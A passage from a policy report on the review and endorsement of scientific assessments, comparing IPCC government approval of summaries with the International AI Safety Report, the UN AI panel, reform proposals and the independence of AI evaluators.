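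The UK institute has not been noticeably cautious in what it publishes. It published its finding about GPT-6 Astra within weeks of OpenAI letting it test the model, and it continued to criticise Mythos 5 after Anthropic reportedly withheld the next version. If fear of losing access does affect the institutes, it is more likely to affect which tests they report than what they write about them. This is hard to check because the British government refuses to say which models it tests.

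Transformer argues instead that even a candid institute has too little power. OpenAI could release GPT-5.5 before the institute had verified the repaired safeguards, and it didn't have to follow the institute's advice. A legal right to test models before release would help with both problems, because a developer couldn't end the testing after a bad report. To make companies act on the results, a government would also need the power to delay a release.

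## Line-by-line government approval at the IPCC

The IPCC publishes its review rules, while AI companies and government institutes mostly keep theirs private. All the governments present must agree to every sentence of the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers, which gives them a power that journal referees and audited departments lack. The evidence suggests that this process rarely adds false statements to a summary but sometimes removes true and important ones.

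### From first draft to plenary

The IPCC assesses published research on climate change and does none of its own. Volunteer scientists write the assessments in three working groups, which cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and how to adapt to them, and ways to reduce emissions. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and each working group's elected officers choose from the nominees.

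Under the procedures that the IPCC (2013) amended during its Fifth Assessment, a working group's report then goes through four stages:

1. Experts review the first draft of the chapters, normally for eight weeks. Governments receive a copy for information.
2. Governments and experts review the second draft, along with a first draft of the summary, for at least eight weeks. Each government sends one combined set of comments.
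3. Governments comment in writing on the final draft of the summary.
4. Government delegates meet the authors and go through the summary line by line.

In the first three stages, governments may only comment. Authors must answer every comment on the chapters but may reject any of them, and each chapter normally has two to four review editors who check that the authors have dealt with the comments properly. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' answers, so anyone can look up what a government asked for. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*, a paper on how well politicians understand IPCC reports, reports 782 authors and almost 200,000 review comments.

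The fourth stage is closer to a negotiation. Delegates object or propose changes from the floor, the scientists leading the session offer new wording, and the text passes once nobody objects. Difficult passages go to a "contact group", a smaller, closed meeting of delegates and authors.

These sessions often overrun. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) describes delegates working around the clock from Friday to Sunday evening on the final summary of the Sixth Assessment, which was particularly hard on small delegations. Governments that can afford to send several delegates have an advantage when sessions run through the night. According to Quartz's *The world's top climate negotiators can't end a meeting*, the IPCC's chair said that the mix of people still present at the end was not what the rules required.

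### Approval, adoption and acceptance

The IPCC uses three words for a government's endorsement, and only one of them involves reading every line.

| Term | What governments do | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Discuss and agree the text line by line | Summaries for Policymakers |
| Adoption | Endorse the text section by section | The longer part of the Synthesis Report, which combines the working groups' findings, and overview chapters of reports on methods |
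| Acceptance | Agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without going through it in detail | The working groups' full reports |

A label on the cover of a working group's full report states that governments accepted the report but did not approve it in detail. The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters.

The authors' main protection during approval is a rule that the summary must be consistent with the chapters. They can refuse a delegate's wording if it contradicts a chapter, but they can't make governments keep a sentence merely because it is true. Each sentence therefore needs the agreement of both scientists and governments, so the process protects readers much better against false statements than against omissions.

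Under the IPCC's principles, one government's objection doesn't have to lead to text being removed. Governments should make every effort to reach consensus, and if they fail, those that disagree can explain their views and have them recorded. But a session can also delete the disputed text, as the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014) explains. Deletion is quicker, which makes it tempting when the session is already a day late.

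Approval can also lead to small changes in the chapters. Authors may edit an accepted chapter to match the approved summary if they list the changes in writing.

### What approval changes

Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared the drafts that governments received with the final versions of eight summaries, four from the Fourth Assessment and four from the Fifth. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%, so governments evidently add text during approval as well as cutting it.

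Mach and colleagues then listed all 886 revisions to one of the eight, the Fifth Assessment's summary on the effects of climate change. Authors made 598 of these before the session, after reading governments' written comments, and the other 288 came during it. The researchers assigned each revision up to two purposes. Clarity and scientific rigour made up 38% of the purposes before the session but 23% during it, while policy relevance rose from 6% to 15%.

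This suggests that much of the gain in clarity doesn't depend on the veto, since most of those revisions followed comments the authors were free to reject. But the authors may have taken the comments more seriously because they knew the same governments would soon have to approve the text.

The researchers were not neutral, since one of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the working group that wrote this summary. Someone else might have seen politics in a change the researchers labelled "policy relevance". Their word counts are less open to this objection. The table shows what happened to some of the most sensitive passages in the Fifth Assessment.

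| Passage | Words in the government draft | Words in the final summary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature | 132 | 217 | +64% |
| Decadal variability, including the apparent pause in warming | 54 | 128 | +137% |
| Cumulative emissions | 145 | 275 | +90% |
| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 | +129% |
| Box on dangerous climate change, effects summary | 445 | 593 | +33% |
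| Box on dangerous climate change, synthesis summary | 156 | 0 | −100% |
| International cooperation | 677 | 233 | −66% |

Sensitive passages usually got longer, probably because adding an example or a caveat is an easy way to settle an argument. Field told the Rainforest Journalism Fund that some statements became "like Christmas trees with 57 different qualifying statements", but said the summary was entirely consistent with the science. Mach and colleagues found that, on several measures, the summaries were as readable as comparable professionally edited documents.

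The passage on cumulative emissions shows how authors can keep text that some governments oppose. It set out the idea of a carbon budget, meaning that warming rises roughly in line with all the carbon dioxide ever emitted. *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea entered the IPCC's reports, describes opposition from China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil at the 2013 session. The IPCC authors had expected opposition because of review comments and rumours, and had prepared the text of their chapter carefully. The passage survived, though it was reportedly the last that governments approved.

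Governments approved only one of the two boxes on dangerous climate change, although both covered the same article of the UN climate convention. Approval seems to depend partly on the mood of a session and how well the scientists chair it, which is a poor basis for deciding what policymakers should know.

### Berlin, April 2014

The largest cuts in the Fifth Assessment came at the Berlin session on reducing emissions, held from 7 to 12 April 2014. Mach and colleagues report that the summary lost three figures and ten figure panels showing emissions from countries grouped by region or income.

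One graph showed that developing countries had produced most of the growth in total emissions since the 1970s. Another showed emissions per person rising quickly in middle-income countries such as China and India, but still much higher in rich countries. A third showed the emissions that other countries produce when they make goods for rich ones. The draft had sorted countries into four income groups: high, upper-middle, lower-middle and low.

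The income groups mattered because governments were negotiating what became the 2015 Paris Agreement. The 1992 UN climate convention had divided countries more simply and placed heavier duties on the developed ones. According to Dialogue Earth's *IPCC author slams report, especially summary*, developing countries feared that the graphs would let rich countries reopen the question of who should bear the burden. The Center for American Progress reports that Saudi Arabia led the objections to the groups, with support from India, Egypt, Venezuela and others.

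According to the official IPCC record (2014), Saudi Arabia and twelve other delegations raised the same objection to the full report, registering reservations about its use of income groups. The Bahamas argued that comparisons between income groups can mislead because countries move between them. Bolivia conceded that the groups might suit scientific results but thought them unsuitable for policymaking. The IPCC attached the written statements to its record, and the graphs stayed in the technical summary and chapters.

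The objecting governments got the graphs removed from the text that required line-by-line approval, but for the full report, which governments could only accept or reject as a whole, they just got their complaints on the record.

The section on international cooperation went through a separate fight. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led the chapter behind it, described the night in a letter to the working group's co-chairs. As Stavins (2014), in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?*, tells it, delegates reached the section at about 10 pm on Friday and wouldn't discuss the draft in the full session. The co-chairs gave a contact group two hours to find acceptable wording. The group removed almost 75% of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples under the headings, and the session approved what was left at about 3 am. (The lower figure in the table comes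 from comparing matching paragraphs in an earlier draft.)

Several members of the contact group were climate negotiators. Stavins did not blame them for defending their countries' interests, but thought that asking them to approve an assessment of research on their own negotiations created an irreconcilable conflict of interest. In *Understanding the IPCC*, a follow-up in *Resources*, Stavins wrote that governments had deleted the passages for reasons other than doubt about their scientific validity.

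### What the authors concluded from Berlin

The co-chairs replied in IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014). They acknowledged that governments had been unlikely to approve all the findings, but pointed out that the authors had agreed to the final text and that the deletions did not affect the chapters. They concluded that the summary remained scientifically credible.

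The authors' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because an author who has spent five years on a report will accept a lot at one in the morning to get it published. Stavins gave in because, he told the Rainforest Journalism Fund, refusing "would have brought down the house of cards".

Three articles in *Science* that July gave competing accounts. David Victor and two of his co-authors on the report thought the cuts had removed useful information, including about how trade affects emissions. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary* (Pidcock, 2014) quotes their complaint that a few countries can block findings that many scientists have agreed are robust. Victor would have preferred a firmer separation between scientists and diplomats, but couldn't imagine governments accepting one.

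In *Political implications of data presentation*, Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014) wanted to keep government approval and have scientists and governments talk earlier. They also argued that grouping countries involves political choices. In their example, reported by Energy Daily, upper-middle-income countries account for 75% of the rise in emissions from 2000 to 2010 if countries are grouped by current income. Grouping them by their income in a different year can change the result considerably.

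Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the co-chairs, and Jan Minx compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. They thought the IPCC would become less relevant to policy unless it found a way to assess past climate policies in its approved summaries.

Dubash and colleagues were right that an apparently neutral graph can favour one side. But the summary could have addressed this by showing two groupings side by side. Deleting the graphs left its readers with neither grouping.

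More discussion might not have helped much either. *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard, 2014) reports that, according to Victor, the drafts had drawn 38,000 comments, almost none of which hinted at the fight over country data. Governments may not have noticed the problem in time, or may have seen little reason to argue in writing when they would have a veto later.

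### The Himalayan glacier error

The IPCC's most famous mistake was in a chapter, which governments could only comment on. The chapter, part of the Fourth Assessment's 2007 report on the effects of climate change, stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Glaciers of that size can't melt so fast, and the chapter's next sentence contradicted the claim by predicting that they would still cover 100,000 square kilometres in 2035.

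The chapter cited a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF. That report had relied on a 1999 *New Scientist* article reporting remarks by an Indian glaciologist. The area figures seem to have come from an older estimate for all glaciers outside the polar regions, and that estimate gave the year as 2350.

During review, one reviewer cited research suggesting that some large glaciers in the region were growing, and Japan's government asked how certain the claim was, but the authors left the date in. The IPCC admitted in January 2010, almost three years after the session, that it had not properly applied its own standards of evidence.

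The United Nations and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. Its report, *Climate Change Assessments* (2010), judged the process successful overall but found that the authors had not adequately considered some comments on the glacier passage. The Fourth Assessment had received about 90,000 comments, and a busy author can easily give a fatal objection no more attention than a minor correction. The council recommended that review editors pick out the most important comments and make sure authors answer them fully. It also wanted governments to comment on the summary in writing before the approval session.

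The IPCC adopted most of the recommendations. According to an IPCC press release, it strengthened its review process and its rules on sources outside peer-reviewed journals. It also created a procedure for investigating and correcting errors after publication.

Line-by-line approval didn't catch this error because the date never appeared in the summary. Even if it had, approval might not have helped, because diplomats can tell when a sentence is awkward for their country but usually know no more about glaciers than the authors do.

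### The leaked comments of 2021

In October 2021 Unearthed, Greenpeace's investigative unit, obtained more than 32,000 comments on a draft of the Sixth Assessment's report on reducing emissions and shared them with the BBC. The comments came from governments, companies and other interested parties.

An adviser to the Saudi oil ministry asked the authors to remove phrases about the need for urgent action. An Australian official rejected the conclusion that countries needed to close coal-fired power plants. Brazil and Argentina, which export a lot of beef, objected to passages on eating less meat. The BBC reported these requests as lobbying, but wrote that the government comments it had read were overwhelmingly constructive.

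The IPCC replied that its authors had no obligation to accept any of the leaked comments. That is correct, and the IPCC would have published the comments itself once the report was finished. The leak mostly let the public read them several months early, just before a major climate conference. The comments show that some governments wanted to weaken the report, but not whether they succeeded.

Governments have a better chance of influencing the text in the approval session. At the 2023 session on the synthesis summary, Finland tried to add that fossil fuels are the root cause of climate change. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, Saudi Arabia resisted and the line was left out. Saudi Arabia also tried to delete the word "adverse" from a reference to the effects of climate change, but failed because Denmark and Chile pointed out that governments had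 already approved it. A government that lets a phrase through once may therefore find it hard to remove later.

### Does the IPCC understate the problem?

There is some evidence that the IPCC has been too cautious, but government approval doesn't seem to be the main reason, even though any government can object to a sentence that worries it.

In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They attributed this mostly to scientists' own norms of restraint and scepticism. A scientist may lose more respect for predicting a disaster that doesn't happen than for failing to predict one that does.

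The best-known example is sea level. The Fourth Assessment's main projections left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because the authors didn't think they could estimate them well enough. *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave, 2012) found that the sea had been rising by about 3.2 millimetres a year, compared with the IPCC's best estimate of 2. But temperatures had risen about as fast as the IPCC projected, so the understatement was not general.

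*Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on one author's experience as an IPCC lead author, suggests that critical review comments may lead scientists to avoid clear statements. Expert reviewers could have this effect as easily as governments.

The figures from Mach and colleagues offer a rough check on whether approval makes it worse. Changing how heavily a statement was qualified made up 5% of the purposes of revisions before the session and 6% of those during it. The shares are nearly the same, but they cover only one summary and don't show whether the changes made statements stronger or weaker.

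The glacier error also shows that the IPCC does not always understate the danger, because it made the danger look much worse than it was. Scientific caution probably explains most of the understatement in the IPCC's numbers, while government approval explains some of the gaps in its summaries. Those gaps are mostly about who emits what and which policies work, the subjects where governments have the most to lose.

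### The case for giving governments a vote

The main argument for approval is that a government can't easily disown a text it has agreed to. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, describes how approval makes member states active participants and gives them ownership of the summary. Dubash and colleagues think this is what sets IPCC reports apart from many other technical reports. Even Victor told Howard that when the IPCC says something firmly, such as that humans have caused most of the changes in climate, readers know there is tremendous consensus behind it.

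Approval also makes officials read the science closely and question its authors. In Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, Field called the process "a little jewel", partly because scientists get to test their explanations on the people who will use them.

Governments have sometimes distanced themselves from texts they approved. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at a UN climate conference, Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait blocked a motion to "welcome" the report. They did not claim that its findings were wrong, and government ownership of a text may do no more than discourage such claims. Approval also does little to bind a new government. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC, whose Sixth Assessment summaries the previous two administrations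 had reviewed or approved.

The other defence is that approval covers only the summary. Anyone who wanted the Berlin graphs could find them in the full report, whereas readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic can't look up the passages the company removed. A government's veto over 33 pages does much less harm when the other 2,000 are public. But few politicians will read those 2,000 pages, so removing a finding from the summary still hides it from many of its intended readers.

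Stavins suggested directing more public attention to the technical summary and the summaries of individual chapters, which governments can comment on but not rewrite. This would take little effort and would keep the approved text for those who value it. The IPCC could also mark where a session had deleted a finding and point readers to the chapter. Governments would probably resist, since the marks would lead people to look for the deleted findings.

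### A report without a summary

Consensus can also fail completely. The UN Environment Programme's *Global Environment Outlook* covers climate, biodiversity, pollution and land, and governments agreed on a summary of its sixth edition in 2019. For the seventh edition, written by 287 scientists from 82 countries, governments met in Nairobi in October 2025 but could not agree on a summary.

Saudi Arabia, Russia and several other countries objected to passages on subjects such as fossil fuels and plastics. The United States stayed away for most of the meeting, then joined remotely at the end to say it could not agree with most of the text. Robert Watson, a co-chair of the report and a former chair of the IPCC, told the BBC that a small number of countries had hijacked the process.

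The UN Environment Programme published the full report in December 2025 without an agreed summary. The scientists kept their findings and got a good deal of press coverage, but they did not get the endorsement that approval is supposed to provide. The failure was at least public, so readers knew that governments had disagreed and roughly why.

Having no agreed summary was not obviously worse than what happened in Berlin. The IPCC got its summary approved there by letting governments delete material they disliked, and readers would not have known that the deleted graphs had existed. The *Global Environment Outlook* could presumably have had a summary too if it had dropped enough of the material governments disliked. A reader who mainly wants to know what the scientists think may be better off with no agreed summary than with a badly cut one, though a negotiator who needs a text that other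 governments have already accepted has more reason to prefer the cut version.

### The Seventh Assessment

Governments now also disagree about when the IPCC should publish its next reports. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that they failed to agree on a timeline for the sixth time in a row when they met in Addis Ababa in October.

The dispute concerns the global stocktake, a review of countries' progress under the Paris Agreement that is due to finish in late 2028. Many governments want all three working group reports in time for it. Others want a slower schedule with more time for government review, according to IISD's *IPCC-63 Reveals Entrenched Positions on AR7 Workplan*. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options that emerged in Addis Ababa.

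| Option | Physical science | Effects and adaptation | Reducing emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Only the first and fourth options would deliver all three reports before the stocktake ends. Even under those options, only the physical science report would be out when the stocktake's technical phase closes in June 2028.

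The case for a slower schedule is reasonable. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, so a 2028 deadline gives them less than three years. Bomzan, who writes for the advocacy group Third World Network, calls this schedule unprecedentedly compressed and presents the alternative as a way to avoid politicising the science. But a government that wanted the reports to have less influence on the stocktake would ask for the same delay, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive is behind a request.

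The October session resumed online from 1 December. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments agreed the 2027 budget early on 4 December, which lets work on the assessment continue, but put off the timeline talks again. The IPCC's rules set a minimum length for each round of review, but no deadline for governments to agree when the reports are due.

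## Review of international scientific reports on AI

Governments have much less power over the two main international reports on AI than over an IPCC summary. They nominate people to comment on the International AI Safety Report, and they appointed the experts behind a newer United Nations report, but they can't remove text from either. This allows both reports to be published quickly, though governments may take them less seriously because they never had to agree to them.

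### How the International AI Safety Report works

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Between the two editions, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) released a shorter *First Key Update* on capabilities in October, and Bengio and colleagues released a second update on safeguards in November.

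The rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short statement of principles and procedures. As Chair, Bengio appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and has the final say over the report's scope and wording. An Expert Advisory Panel, with one nominee from each participating country or international body, meets at least twice during each report and comments on drafts. A secretariat collates those comments, coordinates the resulting edits and advises the Chair on making the text suitable for policymakers.

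The Chair and secretariat try to bring the panel to consensus. If they can't, the Chair decides. Panel members then see a near-final version, and those who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. A nominee therefore has the right to comment and to dissent publicly, but can't block or delay the report.

The UK government said that best practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired these principles. They leave out line-by-line approval, which is probably for the best, but also a much better IPCC practice, publishing every review comment with the authors' reply.

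More people reviewed the second edition. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then went to the panel, the senior advisers, about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers used the feedback "where appropriate". It isn't clear whether the right to a dissenting footnote still applied, because the 2024 procedures covered only the interim and first full versions and called for a review before any later report.

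### "No industry or government influence"

On its web page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the first full edition, the UK government states that there was "no industry or government influence over the content", but also that industry leaders gave valuable input and that the writers included feedback where needed. If the writers changed anything because of a company's comment, the company influenced the content. The government presumably meant that neither companies nor governments could dictate the text. The procedures support that more modest claim, as does Bengio's (2024) statement in the interim version's foreword that the UK had agreed to give the scientists "complete independence".

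Governments still had ways to influence the text. Bengio credited the panel with shaping the interim report's scope, and many panel members are serving officials. The UK government's July 2025 list of members, *International AI Safety Report*, shows that the United States had nominated a Commerce Department lawyer and Türkiye a director general for European and foreign relations. Japan had nominated a company executive, Sony's chief technology officer, for its government seat. By October 2025, the report's own documents described a narrower role for the panel, giving "technical feedback only".

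The secretariat could also influence the report, because whoever collates the comments and coordinates the edits can make an objection look important or minor. Its staff come from the British government's AI Security Institute and from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. Nothing suggests that they abused this position, but outsiders couldn't tell if they had.

Companies probably have the most influence on an international report before its writers start. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) points out that the interim report relied on published sources and had no way to use proprietary data. This spared the report's writers from negotiating redactions with companies, which METR has to do. But when a company cuts a finding from an evaluator's report, it also keeps that finding out of any international report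 that relies on published evidence, regardless of the rules about who reviews the international report.

Bengio could let outsiders check the government's statement by publishing the comments from companies and panel members, along with the writers' replies. Readers could then see, for example, whether OpenAI had asked for changes to a passage about its own models and whether the writers made them.

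### Dissents and changes of scope

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) has a section for differing views with two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. Seoighe found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which could reduce the report's effect on policymakers. Seoighe also wanted future versions to cover the effects of generative AI on information, education and democracy, and called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission.

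Only one of more than 30 members recorded a disagreement. The others may have agreed with the text, or the writers may already have changed what those members disliked. Some may not have cared enough to object in public. The 2026 edition's table of contents lists no section for differing views, although a dissent could appear in a footnote.

The interim version and the first full edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition dropped these subjects to focus on "emerging risks", meaning risks from the most capable systems, though it still covers manipulation and threats to human autonomy. This narrower scope is broadly the opposite of what Seoighe had asked for. One would also not expect it if governments controlled the report, because many countries, as Pouget and colleagues observe, care at least as much about AI's benefits as about its risks.

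Bengio wrote that the change of scope followed "extensive consultation", but did not name who had asked for it. The reasons matter because a change of scope can remove far more than a reviewer's edits. The report stated what it had dropped and said the UN panel would cover the broader concerns.

The new edition also added more specific scenarios and forecasts, drawing on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. Pouget and colleagues had argued that an independent report could include these more easily, because forecasts tend to become political when governments help draft them.

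### The United States and the 2026 edition

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists panel members from 30 countries. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists members from 29 countries, along with the UN, the OECD and the EU. It no longer includes the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, but still includes China.

Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for an explanation. The US government had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization weeks before, so it may have been withdrawing from international commitments in general.

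The American refusal did not stop publication, whereas an American objection at the IPCC could have led to deletions. But the American comments on the drafts are private, so readers can't tell whether the text was softened to keep the United States involved before it left.

A government that backs the International AI Safety Report commits to little. It has nominated someone to the report's panel, and the report states that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. British and Indian ministers wrote signed forewords to the 2026 edition, which are a good place for a government's opinions because readers know whose they are.

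### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations has a similar body with a broader remit, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created it in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals for three years. They must produce one summary report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. The annual report should be relevant to policy without recommending any.

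The UN Secretary-General drew up a list of 40 candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. According to the United Nations, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries had applied. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff can't serve, and every member must disclose conflicts of interest. The members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

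Governments can't alter the panel's text. The resolution lets them give the co-chairs their views up to twice a year, at General Assembly meetings, but it contains no approval step, and the United Nations says the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, reports in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say over nominations. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed rules, so the panel has to write its own.

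Governments did exclude one large subject before the panel had any authors. The resolution confines the panel to non-military uses of AI, so its report leaves out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. At the IPCC, by contrast, a delegation that wants to remove a finding has to argue its case in front of the authors.

Governments also keep some power over the panel. The General Assembly may decide in 2027 whether the panel's terms of reference continue, and it will presumably choose the next 40 members. Members who want the panel to continue therefore have some reason not to offend too many governments at once.

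As of December 2026, the panel's main publication was the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July. The members wrote it in three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The panel plans to follow it with briefs on subjects such as child safety and the environment.

The preliminary report seems to have had less outside review than the International AI Safety Report. Its account of how the panel worked mentions no outside reviewers and describes the text as a foundation for wider consultation with experts. It also says that the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" should surely be "unanimous". The slip is harmless, but a fresh reader would probably have caught it, and might also have caught any more serious errors.

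In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticise the panel for playing down disagreement. Its mandate includes documenting where scientists disagree, but the panel's report presents a broad consensus and adds only that no member has to endorse every point. They want the panel to publish how it chooses priorities, what counts as consensus and how it treats minority views. They are right about dissent, and Bengio could easily remedy the problem by bringing over the footnotes and appendix from the International AI Safety Report's procedures.

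The two reports are also less independent than they might appear, so agreement between them should count for less than two independent opinions. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee on the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel in July 2025. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee on the same advisory panel, is a member of the UN panel. The UN's preliminary report cites the International AI Safety Report as evidence.

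### Carnegie's two tracks

Pouget and colleagues wrote their paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace after a workshop in July 2024, before governments had settled the UN panel's design. They argued that no single report could be fast, rigorous, broad and politically accepted all at once. Involving more governments would win more support but slow the report and give political interests more chances to dilute it.

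One proposal was for two separate reports. The UN would run a slow one, written jointly by scientists and governments and covering a wide range of subjects, roughly as the IPCC does. A separate organisation would publish a report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year, with independent academics in control of the text. Governments might endorse the list of questions for this report but would have little other role. The two groups could share experts and hold joint events, but neither would have to wait for the other.

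The fast report more or less exists, although it still lacks the permanent home that Pouget and colleagues wanted. The UN then created a second fast report instead of the slow one. Its panel looks more like the UN's committee on atomic radiation, whose reports governments review but don't approve. Pouget and colleagues considered that model and thought it would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids the economics of the technology. Independent scientists now produce two annual reports, but there is still no report that governments have agreed to line by line.

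### Oxford's footnotes and votes

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) aims to get both qualities from one report. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government would draft the report each year, and a council of 40 elected member states would then review it. Robert Trager also worked on the Carnegie paper.

Any state on the council could add a footnote recording its dissent, which would let it object publicly without changing what the scientists had written. The council could also change the wording if two thirds of its members agreed, and the final report would need the same majority.

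On a council of 40 states that needs a two-thirds vote to change a sentence or approve the report, 27 states must agree to a change, and 14 can block the whole report. At the IPCC's Berlin session in 2014, 13 delegations formally objected to grouping countries by income. If all 13 had sat on such a council, they would have been one vote short of blocking the report and 14 short of changing it. Each could have added a footnote, but the graphs that grouped countries by income would have stayed in.

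The proposed scheme would protect scientists well against a few determined governments, but not against a large majority. If most states disliked a finding about, for example, their own use of AI for surveillance, they could vote to remove it. The scheme partly guards against this by having the working groups behind the annual report publish their own reports in draft first, so that readers could compare those drafts with what the council approved.

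The table compares the existing reports with the proposals.

| Design | Who decides the wording | What governments can do | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The Chair | Nominate panel members, who comment and may dissent | Yearly, with shorter updates |
| UN panel | Its 40 members | Appoint the members and give views to the co-chairs | Yearly, with briefs |
| Carnegie's independent report | Independent academics | Perhaps endorse the questions | At least yearly |
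| Carnegie's UN report | Scientists and governments together | Approve the text, roughly as at the IPCC | Every few years |
| Oxford's single report | The experts, unless 27 of 40 states vote for a change | Add footnotes, amend by vote and approve | Yearly |

### What endorsement costs in time

The UN's preliminary report cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, a figure that takes a year to draft and approve will be too low by a factor of three to eight by publication. Pouget and colleagues say the IPCC's process takes five to seven years. After five years, the figure would be too low by a factor of about 380 even at the slower rate, if the trend lasted that long.

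Annual reports also go out of date quickly. The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In June, METR's lowest estimate of the task length GPT-5.6 Sol could handle was about 11 hours. METR's figure requires success only half the time, so the true change was smaller than this comparison suggests. But a minister who relied on the February figure in July would still have badly underestimated what the newest models could do.

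Other findings go out of date more slowly. The preliminary report says that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. It also says that there is little evidence on whether rules for AI work. Governments could negotiate over findings like these for a year and the text would still be useful. A slow, approved report makes the most sense for such subjects and the least sense for what the latest models can do.

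Endorsement also means less if the most important government withholds it. The United States declined to endorse even a non-binding report. A vote on the text might have brought it back, but perhaps only if the report dropped the passages that matter most to American companies.

The footnote part of the Oxford proposal seems worth adopting now, with a deadline of a week or two to avoid delays. The voting part would be slower because the council would meet only three times a year. Governments could instead endorse the findings after publication, as the General Assembly does when it passes resolutions acknowledging the radiation committee's reports. They will have an opportunity in 2027, when the co-chairs of the UN's second Global Dialogue on AI Governance are due to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities. The resulting document will be the governments' own, so they can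 argue over every line of it without changing the scientists' report.

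## Money, access and the capture of evaluators

An evaluator that controls every word of its report can still have reasons to please the company it assesses. The company may pay the evaluator, choose it, decide whether to give it access again and later hire its staff. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports in October 2026 but kept some of this influence. The best evidence on how much this influence matters comes from factories in western India.

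### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to get a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. As safeguards, an audit firm can work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports.

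*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards had largely failed. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the business said 10,000 to 15,000 could buy a report. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

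The researchers studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, they changed the rules for a randomly chosen half:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
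- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the bottom quarter 35,000.

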